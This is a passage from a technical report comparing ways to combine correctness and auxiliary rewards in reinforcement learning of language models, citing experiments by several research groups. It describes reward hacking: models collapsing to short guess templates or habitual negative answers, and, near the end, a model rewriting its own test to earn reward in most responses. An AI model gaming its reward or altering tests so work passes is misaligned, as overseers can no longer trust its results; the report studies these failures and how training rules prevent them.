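| Negative answer | 4B | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.041 | 0.616 |
| Under 60 ms | 1.7B | 0.176 | 0.325 | 0.096 | – |
| Under 60 ms | 4B | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.350 | – |
| Under 3 ms | 1.7B | 0.176 | 0.325 | 0.000 | – |
| Under 3 ms | 4B | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.108 | – |

Equal weights did badly in all eight cases. With the brevity reward, the average response shrank from more than 300 tokens to 9, a bare answer template like the one shown earlier. With the reward for negative answers, at least 99.9% of final answers were negative. With the 3-millisecond reward, 98% of the smaller model's programs and 91% of the larger one's exited within the limit. The 60-millisecond reward did help the larger model in one way. It raised the share of programs that were both correct and faster than the human reference solution from 16.4% to 20.1%, but pass@4 fell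 from 0.593 to 0.350.

The untrained models are a poor baseline in mathematics. Their responses averaged 479 and 497 tokens, close to the limit of 512, so the limit probably cut off many of them before they reached an answer. A nine-token guess contains an answer, which may explain why the larger model scored higher after collapsing into guesses than before training. Correctness-only training is therefore probably a more informative baseline.

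Dr.GRPO with equal weights collapsed in the same way, with pass@4 of 0.174 and 0.212 under the brevity reward and below 0.04 under the reward for negative answers. This fits the threshold on average reward, since a weight of 1 is above every ρ below 1. Li and colleagues didn't run Dr.GRPO with unequal weights, so their experiments don't show whether leaving out the division would make a small weight safe in a real model.

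They also tried the equal-weight sum with a penalty for drifting away from the untrained model. A weak penalty didn't prevent the collapse. A penalty a hundred times as strong prevented it but also stopped the model from learning, and accuracy stayed close to the untrained level.

### What a smaller weight changed

The 0.9/0.1 sum is equivalent to C + wA with w = 0.11. With the reward for negative answers, this weight was safe for the 4B model, which gave negative answers 4.1% of the time and reached a pass@4 of 0.616, close to the 0.634 from correctness alone. But the 1.7B model, trained the same way, gave negative answers 99.9% of the time. With the brevity reward, both models collapsed at this weight.

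Li and colleagues also trained the 1.7B model with the reward for negative answers at auxiliary weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. At every weight, nearly all answers ended up negative, and accuracy on a single try fell to 2–3%, compared with 31% for correctness-only training. A smaller weight only delayed the collapse, though they tested none below 0.1.

Groups with no correct answer may explain why a weight of 0.1 was too large. Before training, the 1.7B model solved 6.8% of the test problems on a single try. If the training problems were as hard as the test problems, at least 57% of its first groups of eight had no correct answer. (The figure is 0.932⁸ if all problems were equally hard, and unequal difficulty raises it.) In every such group the weight cancels, and a lone negative answer gets +2.65.

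Initial difficulty doesn't explain why the 4B model escaped, though. It solved only 4.9% of the problems before training, so even more of its groups had no correct answer. But it reached a higher accuracy when trained on correctness alone, 50% compared with 31%, so it may have escaped because it learned fast enough to make all-wrong groups rare before negative answers took over. Li and colleagues don't test this.

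Accuracy can also collapse late in training. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, trained on the equal-weight sum of correctness and the reward for negative answers, stayed within 2% of the correctness-only model's accuracy for most of the run. Its accuracy then fell to 4.4%, compared with 70.8% for correctness alone.

A collapse can also be hard to see from accuracy if the model was never accurate. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored only 20.1% on the hard mathematics problems when trained on correctness alone. When it was trained on the sum of correctness and brevity, its responses had a median length of 8 tokens, yet it still scored 17.2%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see a drop of about three percentage points and might accept it in exchange for shorter answers.

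### Sums that did not collapse

Some of Li and colleagues' own sums did better. With a limit of 128 tokens, the equal-weight sum reduced a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to guesses of 6 to 8 tokens, on problems it finds easier. The 8-billion-parameter version learned to reason within that limit and kept its accuracy between 55% and 62%, still well below the 76.6% from correctness alone. With a 512-token limit, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's median response shrank from 586 tokens to 9 early in training, recovered, and then swung back and forth. The model finished at 57.9% accuracy, compared with 70.8% from correctness alone.

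In the NVIDIA experiments, the sum did much less harm. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on correctness plus their 4,000-token length reward, which the model earned even when its answer was wrong. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and tried four weights on length. The table shows the results for GRPO on MATH (a set of competition problems), on the harder AIME, and on average over five benchmarks. "Over" is the share of responses longer than 4,000 tokens.

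| Weight on length | MATH accuracy | MATH over | AIME accuracy | AIME over | Average accuracy | Average over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.6% | 26.0% | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% | 54.2% |
| 1.0 | 94.1% | 0.5% | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.75 | 93.5% | 0.3% | 51.2% | 2.5% | 67.8% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 94.2% | 0.6% | 52.1% | 2.3% | 68.7% | 0.9% |
| 0.25 | 94.0% | 0.5% | 53.3% | 4.9% | 68.8% | 2.1% |

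No weight caused a collapse. Even at equal weights, average accuracy was slightly higher than before training, and almost every response met the limit. Lowering the length reward's weight from 1.0 to 0.5 barely changed how many responses were too long. More AIME responses exceeded the limit only at 0.25. Liu and colleagues base their warning about relying on weights to set priorities on these results.

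The AIME accuracies are more orderly, rising by about one point each time the weight falls, but all four are below the untrained model's 55.4%. The experiment did not include a model trained on correctness alone, which might have scored above or below 55.4%, so it is uncertain how much the length reward lowered AIME accuracy.

### Why the length limit matters

The two-reward model may explain why a 4,000-token limit lowers accuracy so little. Its "short guess" can stand for any way of responding that always meets the limit, with η as the accuracy of responding that way. Switching to it from a genuine attempt lowers accuracy by (1 − η)ρ. If the limit is generous, the model can meet it while still reasoning, so η is close to the accuracy of an attempt and the loss is small, even though the theorem could apply in full.

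Untrained models gave correct answers within the 4,000-token limit far more often than within the 200-token limit. On MATH, the DeepSeek model was correct 93.6% of the time before training and stayed within 4,000 tokens 74.0% of the time, so at least 67.6% of its responses did both. With the 200-token limit, only 0.6% of responses from the untrained 1.7B Qwen model and 0.3% from the 4B model were both correct and short. Training on correctness alone raised these figures only to 4.3% and 11.8%. AIME falls between these cases, with 14.4% of the DeepSeek model's responses meeting the 4,000-token limit before training, and it is also where accuracy fell.

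A reward that every response earns also stops affecting training. If all responses in a group are within the limit, each gets the same w, which cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean, so only correctness distinguishes them. In a smaller NVIDIA run on a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness dropped. Correctness then partly recovered but declined again after about 400 steps. With a 200-token limit, the Qwen models reached the maximum length reward by writing nine-token templates. The length reward then no longer affected the advantages either, but the groups contained almost no reasoning for the correctness reward to reinforce.

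How much accuracy falls when responses get shorter also depends on the question. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 responses to each question from Qwen3 models and compared accuracy with length. On questions that a model solves between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy was highest near the average length of its correct responses, or slightly below it, and fell for much shorter or longer ones. Length made little difference on easier or harder questions. A limit far above the usual length of a correct response doesn't affect the questions of middling difficulty. In Li and colleagues' runs, however, correctness-only training produced responses averaging 310 to 328 tokens, so a 200-token limit required most of them to become much shorter.

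The two experiments differ in the models' starting accuracy as well as the limit. The DeepSeek model solved 55% of AIME problems before training, while the Qwen models started at 5–7% on their problems and had many more groups with no correct answer. Neither team varied the limit on its own, so we can't separate the effect of a generous limit from the effect of starting with an accurate model using their results.

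### A length term that changes sign

He and colleagues also tested a fixed length penalty, using the reward C − L/L_max, where L is the response length and L_max is the maximum allowed. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on it, responses at first became shorter without a loss of accuracy. Later the average length began to rise again, mostly because wrong responses became longer. They suggest that the penalty damaged the model's ability to finish a valid solution, so more of its responses became incoherent. When they reversed the sign to reward longer responses, the model's reasoning became longer and increasingly repeated itself.

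Their own method chooses the sign separately for each question and each group. It sorts the group by length, splits it into a shorter and a longer half, and compares how many answers are correct in each. The reward is

C + d × L/L_max

where d is −1 if the shorter half is more accurate, +1 if the longer half is, and 0 if they are equal. This is still a sum, and a wrong answer can gain or lose reward because of its length.

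The formula avoids the case where the weight cancels. If all the answers in a group are wrong, both halves have an accuracy of zero, so d is 0 and every response gets the same reward. GRPO then learns nothing from the group, whereas a fixed brevity reward would reinforce the short wrong answers. The formula also always ranks correct responses above wrong ones. When d is −1, correct responses get at least 0 and wrong ones less than 0. When d is +1, correct responses get more than 1 and wrong ones at most 1.

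He and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on MATH with groups of 16 responses and compared the signed term with correctness-only GRPO. The table gives average accuracy and length over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Correctness only | With the signed length term |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 41.18%, 9,049 tokens | 43.82%, 8,154 tokens |
| 4B | 54.76%, 7,767 tokens | 57.38%, 6,907 tokens |
| 8B | 58.62%, 8,371 tokens | 59.62%, 7,707 tokens |

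On average, all three models became more accurate and wrote less, although not on every benchmark. The 8B model, for example, scored 53.85% on AIME 2025 with the signed term and 55.42% without it. Halving the length term lowered the 1.7B model's average accuracy to 42.23% and lengthened its responses to 9,056 tokens, and the other two models also had a worse balance of accuracy and length. For this reward, the direction of the length term seems to matter more than keeping it small.

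The signed term can still reward guessing if a guess happens to be right. Suppose a group contains several short guesses, one of them correct by luck, and every long attempt fails. The shorter half is then more accurate, so d becomes −1 and the wrong guesses score higher than the long attempts.

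## Paying the bonus only on correct answers

A weighted sum can fail on hard prompts because a short wrong answer still earns the auxiliary reward. A gate prevents this by withholding the auxiliary reward unless the answer is correct.

### Versions of the gate

Liu and colleagues write the gate as a threshold on the correctness reward. They replace A with

A′ = A if C ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

and train on C + wA′. They credit the idea to two papers from 2025, one of them by their own group. In their mathematics experiments C is 1 or 0 and t is 1, so the total is C + wCA, which equals C(1 + wA).

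The threshold has to be chosen more carefully when C gives partial credit. Suppose C is the share of tests a program passes, w is 1 and t is 0.5. A short program that passes half the tests then gets 1.5, while a long program that passes all of them gets 1. Liu and colleagues avoid this in their programming experiments by giving the length reward only when every test passes.

Li and colleagues call their method Trust-Anchored Gating. It begins with a step that selects which reward will act as the gate, and in all their experiments that step selected correctness. Training then uses

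C(1 + λA)/(1 + λ)

The constant 1/(1 + λ) has no effect in GRPO, so for binary rewards this rule trains the model exactly as the threshold version does with w = λ. With several auxiliary rewards, the numerator becomes 1 + λ₁A₁ + λ₂A₂ + … and the denominator 1 + λ₁ + λ₂ + ….

Both versions use a fixed target, such as 200 or 4,000 tokens. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, measure length against the other correct responses to the same question. If ℓ is the length of a correct response, and ℓ_min and ℓ_max are the lengths of the shortest and longest correct ones, its length reward is

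α(1 − δ) × (ℓ_max − ℓ)/(ℓ_max − ℓ_min) + δ

and a wrong response gets 0. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The floor δ, between 0 and 1, guarantees a minimum to every correct response, and α sets how steeply the reward falls with length. With α = 1 and δ = 0.2, correct responses of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens get 1, 0.6 and 0.2.

Han and colleagues add this bonus to the correctness reward, so the floor acts as extra reward for a correct answer. With equal weights and the values above, the longest correct response gets 1.2 in total and the shortest gets 2, the same ratio as a λ of 0.67. Without the floor, the ratio would match a λ of 1. Because the scale is relative, the difference in reward between the shortest and longest stays the same whether their lengths differ by ten tokens or by thousands. The method does not gate its format reward on correctness, so a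 wrong answer can still earn it.

*Observe-R1* (2025), a training method for models that reason about images, gives a bonus only to the simplest correct response above a minimum length. The minimum prevents a lucky guess with no reasoning from earning the bonus.

### Why guessing stops paying

Under C(1 + λA), a policy that never answers correctly gets no reward, however short its answers are. On the earlier prompt with a 10% solve rate, a guess now gets a reward of 0, while a long attempt gets 0.1 on average, so always guessing is no longer the best policy.

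The gate also fixes the problem caused by group normalisation. If all eight responses are wrong, they all get 0, and the group contributes nothing to the update. In the earlier pair of groups, which had one correct answer between them, the summed reward with w = 0.001 moved the model towards guessing. With the gate, the average advantage is +0.11 for attempts and −0.19 for guesses. The value of λ doesn't matter here, because neither group contains a short correct answer.

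Even when only correct answers earn the bonus, the most accurate policy may not earn the highest reward. Suppose a model can solve a prompt on 50% of its long attempts, or on 30% of short attempts that meet the length target. With λ = 1, the average reward is 0.5 for the long attempts and 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 for the short ones, so the policy that maximizes reward is 20 percentage points less accurate.

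Paying the bonus only on correct answers limits how much accuracy the best policy can give up. A correct response earns between 1 and 1 + λ, so a policy's average reward lies between its accuracy and 1 + λ times its accuracy. If the most accurate policy has accuracy p, it earns at least p, so the policy with the highest average reward must have an accuracy of at least p/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the best policy keeps at least half of the achievable accuracy, and with λ = 0.25 it keeps at least four-fifths. The plain weighted sum has no such limit, and on the 10% prompt its best policy had an accuracy of zero. The limit holds for methods that maximize the average reward, such as Dr.GRPO. GRPO can break it on easy prompts, as a later example shows.

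### A theorem for the gated reward

In the two-reward model, Li and colleagues' Theorem 2 reverses the result for equal weights. It keeps the earlier theorem's assumptions about η, the group size and the training updates. It also requires λ > 0 and a nonzero initial probability for every action. The primary success rate ρ may now equal 1 but must be above 0, so that a genuine attempt sometimes succeeds without the bonus.

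Under these assumptions, the probability of a genuine attempt tends to 1 from any starting policy. The proof reuses the argument for the plain sum with the guess and the attempt exchanged:

1. A short wrong answer gets 0, the lowest possible reward. Its advantage is zero if all rewards in the group are equal and negative otherwise.
2. An attempt never does worse than a guess with the same luck. With probability η both have joint success and earn 1. Otherwise the guess earns 0, while the attempt earns 1/(1 + λ) with probability ρ. The attempt therefore has the higher average advantage.
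3. It follows, as in the earlier proof, that the average advantage is positive for attempts and negative for null responses. The null responses disappear first, and then the guesses do.

In the earlier illustration where the sum reached 99% guesses after 10,235 updates, the gate reached 99% attempts after 395.

Training with the gate can be very slow on hard prompts. An attempt earns (1 − η)ρ/(1 + λ) more than a guess on average, which is a small difference when ρ is small or η is close to 1. With ρ = 0.1, η = 0.95 and λ = 0.5, a model that starts by guessing half the time and attempting one-fifth of the time needs 1.2 million updates. If ρ is 0 and η is above 0, an attempt and a guess earn the same, and the model settles on whichever it did more often at the start. If both are 0, no answer is ever correct and the policy never changes.

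The size of λ doesn't affect the end point of training. The proof covers every positive λ, and also λ = 0, which is training on correctness alone. It can affect the speed, since a larger λ narrows the gap between a long correct answer and a wrong one. In the cases that Li and colleagues computed, a larger λ never made training faster, though they don't claim this holds in general. When η is 0, λ has no effect because no response earns the bonus.

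The theorem doesn't cover the hurried attempt from the example above, because the two-reward model has no such action. Real reasoning models can hurry, and only experiments can show how much accuracy they lose by doing so.

### Results in mathematics and programming

Li and colleagues trained models using the gated rule with λ = 1, on the same problems and with the same models and four auxiliary rewards as in their weighted-sum experiments. The table compares the gated rule with correctness-only training.

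| Auxiliary reward | Model | pass@4, correctness only | pass@4, gated | Change in the rewarded property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 tokens | 1.7B | 0.481 | 0.453 | Mean length 328 → 220 tokens |
| Under 200 tokens | 4B | 0.634 | 0.581 | Mean length 310 → 175 tokens |
| Negative answer | 1.7B | 0.481 | 0.494 | Negative answers 3.6% → 3.3% |
| Negative answer | 4B | 0.634 | 0.632 | Negative answers 3.9% → 4.1% |
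| Under 60 ms | 1.7B | 0.325 | 0.355 | Mean running time 359 → 307 ms |
| Under 60 ms | 4B | 0.593 | 0.595 | Mean running time 486 → 434 ms |
| Under 3 ms | 1.7B | 0.325 | 0.335 | Exits within 3 ms 31.8% → 31.0% |
| Under 3 ms | 4B | 0.593 | 0.585 | Exits within 3 ms 25.5% → 27.7% |

None of the eight runs collapsed. The two rewards that correct answers can rarely or never earn had almost no effect, which is the gate's purpose. The brevity reward made responses 33% shorter for the 1.7B model and 44% shorter for the 4B model. It also raised the share of responses that were both correct and short from 4.3% to 16.4% for the 1.7B model and from 11.8% to 33.2% for the 4B model, more than any other rule tested.

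Brevity reduced accuracy somewhat. Li and colleagues estimate the noise in their test results at about 0.02, so the smaller model's 0.028 drop in pass@4 is close to the noise, but the larger model's 0.053 drop is more than twice the noise. The larger model's single-try accuracy fell more than its pass@4, from 50.3% to 43.8%.

The gains in program speed are modest. The 4B model wrote programs that were both correct and faster than the human reference solution 21.5% of the time, compared with 16.4% after correctness-only training. The 1.7B model did not improve, at 9.9% compared with 10.3%. In one example, the model trained on correctness alone used a nested loop, while the gated model used a single pass that keeps running totals. The test set has only 185 problems, so the 1.7B model's gain of 0.03 in pass@4 amounts to about six problems.

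The brevity reward lowered accuracy more in other models. With the 128-token limit, correctness-only training reached 76.6% single-try accuracy on both Llama models. The gated rule reached 65.7% on the 3-billion-parameter model, cutting average response length from 504 to 189 tokens, and 62.7% on the 8-billion-parameter model, cutting it from 379 to 139. For the larger model, the plain sum reached between 55% and 62%, so the gate had little or no advantage. Every rule that shortened these models' responses lowered their accuracy. With the reward for negative answers, the gated rule matched correctness-only training on both models.

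The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost less. With a 512-token limit, it finished at 66.3% when only correct answers earned the bonus, compared with 70.8% when trained on correctness alone and 57.9% when trained on the sum of the two rewards.

Li and colleagues also rewarded brevity and negative answers together, giving both bonuses only when the answer was correct. The 1.7B and 4B Qwen models reached 25.5% and 45.2% accuracy on a single try, which was 82% and 90% of their accuracy when trained on correctness alone. They answered briefly 59% and 66% of the time and gave no more negative answers than usual. Simply adding the three rewards left both models below 2% accuracy, with short answers that were always negative.

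### What the bonus size changed

Li and colleagues repeated the brevity experiment on the 1.7B model with five values of λ. The table divides the short responses into correct and wrong ones. The first row is correctness-only training.

| λ | Accuracy on a single try | Short and correct | Short and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.0% | 4.3% | 7.1% |
| 0.25 | 26.2% | 14.2% | 38.3% |
| 0.5 | 27.0% | 13.2% | 30.0% |
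| 1 | 28.2% | 16.4% | 38.6% |
| 2 | 25.6% | 16.9% | 45.1% |
| 4 | 25.4% | 16.5% | 44.7% |

Accuracy varied by less than three points over a sixteen-fold range of λ, so the gate is much less sensitive to its setting than a weighted sum, where a weight that worked for one model failed for another. But even with the smallest bonus, λ = 0.25, accuracy was still almost five points below correctness-only training.

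With λ = 1, 38.6% of responses were short and wrong (last column), over five times the share after correctness-only training. This is surprising because the rule gives no reward for short wrong answers. But whether a short solution will succeed can't be known in advance, so if the model learns to solve problems in fewer steps because that sometimes gets the full reward, it will also write short solutions that fail.

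Most of these failures seem to have replaced long failures. Long wrong responses fell from 61.9% of the total with correctness-only training to 33.2% at λ = 1, while long correct ones fell from 26.7% to 11.8%. Short correct responses rose by 12 points, offsetting most of the drop in long correct ones. A user would get slightly fewer correct answers, and many of the wrong ones would arrive sooner.

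### The 4,000-token limit with a gate

Liu and colleagues tested the gate on their 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, again with the 4,000-token limit, using four length weights. Accuracy dropped only slightly early in training, then gradually recovered. The table shows the final results for GRPO with the gate.

| Weight on length | AIME accuracy | AIME over 4,000 tokens | Average accuracy | Average over 4,000 tokens |
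|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% | 54.2% |
| 1.0 | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% | 10.7% |
| 0.75 | 55.5% | 38.3% | 70.0% | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 56.5% | 43.8% | 70.4% | 17.1% |
| 0.25 | 56.8% | 51.2% | 70.6% | 20.2% |

At equal weights, paying the bonus only on correct answers raised AIME accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3%, still below the untrained model. But it also raised the share of AIME responses that exceeded the limit from 2.1% to 29.2%.

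With the gate, each reduction in the weight also had the expected effect of producing more accurate answers and more responses over the limit, both on AIME and on average. Without the gate, halving the weight had barely changed the share of long responses. The three lower weights with the gate also restored AIME accuracy to at least the untrained level.

The gate's usefulness depends on how strictly the developer needs to enforce the length limit. The ungated sum with a weight of 0.25 reached the same 53.3% on AIME as the gate with a weight of 1, and only 4.9% of its responses were too long. Its average accuracy was also slightly higher (68.8% compared with 68.3%), so the gate gained nothing at that level of accuracy. The gate helped a developer who wanted the highest accuracy and would accept more long responses, since no ungated weight under GRPO exceeded 53.3% on AIME. The same gated reward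 gave better results with the separate normalisation that Liu and colleagues propose.

They also tried adding an ungated reward in programming, for running without errors, after training on the share of tests passed and the gated length reward. Under GRPO, the share of programs that crashed or failed to compile fell on all four benchmarks, from 14.1% to 3.9% in the best case. The share of tests passed changed by between −0.7 and +2.4 points. The share of responses over the length limit rose on three of the four benchmarks, by up to six points. The ungated reward may have been safe because every program that passes all its tests earns it, which isn't true of the length reward.

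### Easy prompts, where every answer is correct

When every response in a group is correct, correctness-only training learns nothing from that group. With a gate, the rewards in such a group differ only by the bonus, and GRPO divides by their standard deviation, so the size of λ has no effect. If three of eight correct responses are short, they again get advantages of +1.29 and the long ones get −0.77, whether λ is 1 or 0.001. A weighted sum has the same problem in groups where every response is wrong.

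Developers generally want shorter answers on easy prompts, so this pressure is often useful, but it can also make the model less accurate. Suppose long attempts at a prompt are correct 99% of the time, short ones are correct 90% of the time, and λ is 0.001. The average reward is 0.990 for long attempts and 0.901 for short ones, so the best policy is to write long answers. In a group with four of each, all eight are correct 63% of the time, and each short response then gets +1 and each long one gets −1. Averaged over all outcomes, the advantage is +0.50 for short responses and −0.50 for long ones. GRPO therefore moves the model towards short, less accurate answers, even though the bonus is tiny.

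Wrong answers counteract this when they appear. In a group with one wrong answer, four long correct ones and three short correct ones, with λ = 0.1, the short correct responses get an advantage of +0.54, the long correct ones +0.25 and the wrong one −2.62. The value of λ affects these advantages because the rewards take three different values, whereas it has no effect in a group with only two. Dr.GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it keeps the intended scale in every group and a small λ produces a small advantage.

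This may be part of why a smaller λ did not recover the lost accuracy in Li and colleagues' runs. They don't report how many of their training groups were entirely correct, so this explanation is untested.

### Hard prompts, where no answer is correct

If the model never solves a prompt, it never receives the bonus there, so training doesn't directly encourage shorter failed attempts. A developer might want those to be shorter too, because long failures take as much compute to generate as long successes. The many over-length AIME responses in the gated NVIDIA runs fit this explanation, although Liu and colleagues don't say how many of them were wrong. In Li and colleagues' runs, however, wrong answers did get shorter, presumably because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt.

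A related problem arises when the model solves a prompt but never briefly, because the gate can reward a short correct answer only if one appears among the sampled responses. Han and colleagues sampled 500 answers to one maths problem from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and found that answers under 1,000 tokens were extremely rare.

They responded by having the training program shorten the model's answers. The model writes its full reasoning, and the program cuts it at several points, inserts a sentence such as "I have enough information to get the final answer", and has the model finish from there. In a test on 500 problems from MATH, the model kept over 90% of its correct answers when given only the first three-quarters of its reasoning, and about 75% when given the first half. Cutting the reasoning therefore yields many short correct answers that the gated length reward can reinforce.

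The table compares this method with the untrained models and with DAPO, the GRPO variant that Han and colleagues built it on. The figures are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | DAPO | Cut reasoning with gated length reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 58.9%, 4,765 tokens | 61.1%, 3,822 tokens | 63.3%, 2,710 tokens |
| 7B | 74.5%, 4,026 tokens | 76.0%, 3,405 tokens | 75.2%, 2,999 tokens |

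The smaller model became more accurate than with DAPO and wrote 29% less. The larger one wrote 12% less and scored 0.8 points lower than with DAPO, though still higher than the untrained model. The method changes the training samples and the reward together, so the comparison doesn't show how much of either result comes from the gate.

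## Products, minimums and format as a precondition

Papers describe both the strict product, C × A, and the gated rule, C(1 + λA)/(1 + λ), as multiplicative, but the two give different rewards to a correct answer that misses the auxiliary target (A = 0). The strict product gives it 0. The gated rule gives it 1/(1 + λ), which is 0.5 at λ = 1, 0.2 at λ = 4 and 0.01 at λ = 99. As λ grows, the gated rule approaches the strict product.

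### What a correct answer earns without the bonus

The table shows both rules applied to the earlier group of eight responses. Five are wrong, two are correct but long, and one is correct and short. The last three columns show GRPO advantages.

| Rule | Reward for correct but long | Wrong | Correct but long | Correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated, λ = 1 | 0.5 | −0.71 | +0.71 | +2.12 |
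| Gated, λ = 4 | 0.2 | −0.54 | +0.08 | +2.55 |
| Gated, λ = 9 | 0.1 | −0.46 | −0.15 | +2.62 |
| Strict product | 0 | −0.38 | −0.38 | +2.65 |

In this group, the long correct answers get a negative advantage once λ exceeds 5. This threshold is lower when more of the group is both correct and short. With four short correct responses, even λ = 1 gives the long correct ones a negative advantage.

The strict product also changes which policy is best. Suppose a model's long attempts at a prompt are right 90% of the time but never earn the brevity reward, while its short guesses earn it and are right 5% of the time. Under the gated rule C(1 + λA), long attempts earn 0.9 on average and guesses earn 0.05 × (1 + λ), so guessing is better only when λ is above 17. Under the strict product, long attempts earn 0 and guesses earn 0.05, so guessing is better. The gated rule guarantees that the best policy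 keeps at least 1/(1 + λ) of the achievable accuracy, but this bound approaches zero as λ grows.

In the two-reward model, the strict product gives a short guess and a genuine attempt the same reward, 1 with probability η and 0 otherwise, regardless of the primary success rate ρ. If η is above 0, GRPO converges to whichever was more common at the start, as it does under the gated rule when ρ is 0. The convergence theorem that Li and colleagues proved for the gated rule therefore doesn't extend to the strict product.

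The product still describes some goals accurately, although it can be hard to learn from. For example, if a control program must answer within a deadline, a correct answer that arrives late is worthless.

### The minimum rule in training

Li and colleagues trained their Qwen3 models on min(C, A), which equals the strict product for binary rewards. The table compares the resulting pass@4 with the pass@4 they got from the other rules.

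| Auxiliary reward | Model | Correctness only | Gated, λ = 1 | Minimum | Behaviour under the minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 tokens | 1.7B | 0.481 | 0.453 | 0.142 | Mean length 9 tokens |
| Under 200 tokens | 4B | 0.634 | 0.581 | 0.219 | Mean length 9 tokens |
| Negative answer | 1.7B | 0.481 | 0.494 | 0.387 | 3.9% negative answers |
| Negative answer | 4B | 0.634 | 0.632 | 0.051 | 76.1% negative answers |

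With the brevity reward, both models collapsed to the same nine-token template as with the plain sum, even though a short wrong answer now received no reward.

The minimum rule rewards only answers that are both correct and short, but training with it produced a smaller share of them than training with the gated rule did, 12.5% compared with 16.4% for the 1.7B model and 20.5% compared with 33.2% for the 4B model. The models trained with the gated rule would have scored higher on the minimum rule's own reward, so a better policy existed that training on the minimum rule didn't find.

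The likely reason is that the rule rarely gives any reward early in training. Before training, fewer than 1% of either model's responses were both correct and short. If the training problems were as hard as the test problems, at most 5% of the smaller model's first groups of eight responses contained one that was both, and at most 2% of the larger model's did. In all the other groups, every response got 0, including the long correct ones, so GRPO learned nothing from them.

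When a group did contain one correct short answer, it got an advantage of +2.65 whether the model had reasoned its way there or guessed. A bare template always meets the length limit, and by the end of training it was right on 12% to 21% of the problems. A long correct solution received no reward, so the model had no incentive to learn to solve problems first and shorten the solutions later. The gated rule rewards that intermediate step. Li and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it fits the order of the results.

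With the reward for negative answers, about 95% of the problems have no response that is both correct and negative. Every response to those problems gets 0, so their groups have no effect. The model learns only from the remaining problems, where it can earn the reward either by solving the problem or by habitually giving negative answers, and the other groups do not penalise that habit.

The 1.7B model learned to solve problems. Its pass@4 rose from 0.140 before training to 0.387, although only about one problem in twenty could earn it a reward. It gave negative answers no more often than a model trained on correctness alone. The 4B model learned to give negative answers instead, and its single-try accuracy fell to 7% of what correctness-only training achieved. Under the 0.9/0.1 weighted sum, the 1.7B model collapsed and the 4B model did not, so model size doesn't predict which rule is safe.

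### Multiplying by a learned score

An auxiliary score can also take any value between 0 and 1. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) multiplied correctness by D, an estimate of the probability that a person wrote the response. D comes from a discriminator, a second network that learns during training to tell human-written examples from the model's outputs. They call the result a gated reward, but it is a strict product in this report's terms, because a correct response with D near 0 receives almost no reward.

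They show that the average reward factorises:

average reward = pass rate × average score

If 60% of responses are correct and the correct ones have an average D of 0.3, the average reward is 0.18. They write the second factor as an average over all responses, but the equation is exact only when the average covers just the correct ones, since wrong ones earn 0 whatever their D. The difference matters little in their method, because they train the discriminator only on responses that pass the check.

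The discriminator's output can pass through a function g before the multiplication. Damani and colleagues say g should never be negative and should have an upper limit. The table applies four common choices of g to a response that the discriminator scores low and one that it scores high.

| g(D) | At D = 0.3 | At D = 0.99 | Never negative | Has an upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log(D/(1 − D)) | −0.85 | 4.60 | No | No |
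| log(1 + D/(1 − D)) | 0.36 | 4.61 | Yes | No |
| √(D/(1 − D)) | 0.65 | 9.95 | Yes | No |
| D | 0.30 | 0.99 | Yes | Yes |

With the first function, a correct response with D = 0.3 gets −0.85 and a wrong one gets 0, so a higher pass rate lowers the average reward. The lack of an upper limit also produces outliers that make the training updates noisy. With the square root, for example, a correct response at D = 0.99 gets about ten times the reward of one at D = 0.5. Damani and colleagues therefore use D itself.

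They argue that the product puts correctness first without any weight to tune. It does rank every correct response above every wrong one, but the scale of D acts as a built-in weight, so the policy with the highest average reward can be less accurate than another. For example, a policy that is right 60% of the time with an average D of 0.3 earns 0.18, while one that is right 40% of the time with an average D of 0.5 earns 0.20.

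Their training also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so if the discriminator became so good that D was 0.02 for every correct response, the advantages would be tiny and the model would hardly learn to be correct. They limit this by updating the discriminator only when its accuracy on the latest outputs is below 80%.

### The product compared with a sum

Damani and colleagues tested the product on two tasks where they also tried the sum C + D.

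In the bug-fixing task, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model repairs Python programs. C is 1 if the repaired program passes all its tests, and the human examples are real fixes, which tend to be small. The task has 22,000 training examples and 500 test examples. Training on correctness alone produced accurate programs, but the model rewrote them from scratch despite instructions in the prompt not to. Training on D alone kept the edits small but didn't improve accuracy. Training on the product raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as high as with correctness alone, and edit sizes closely matched those of human fixes.

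The second task, Countdown-Code, has a deliberate flaw. The model must combine three or four integers to reach a target, and it returns two files, its solution and the test for it. It is supposed to leave the test unchanged, but the reward comes from running the solution against the returned test, so rewriting the test also earns C = 1. The researchers measured true accuracy separately with the original test. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 15,000 examples and tested it on 800. The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10% of them contained the cheat.

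Models trained on C alone cheated in more than 96% of responses, even with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. With the product, cheating fell to 1% and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as that of a model trained on the original test. Cheating still appeared around step 30 but then disappeared. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to recognise it as the model's work.

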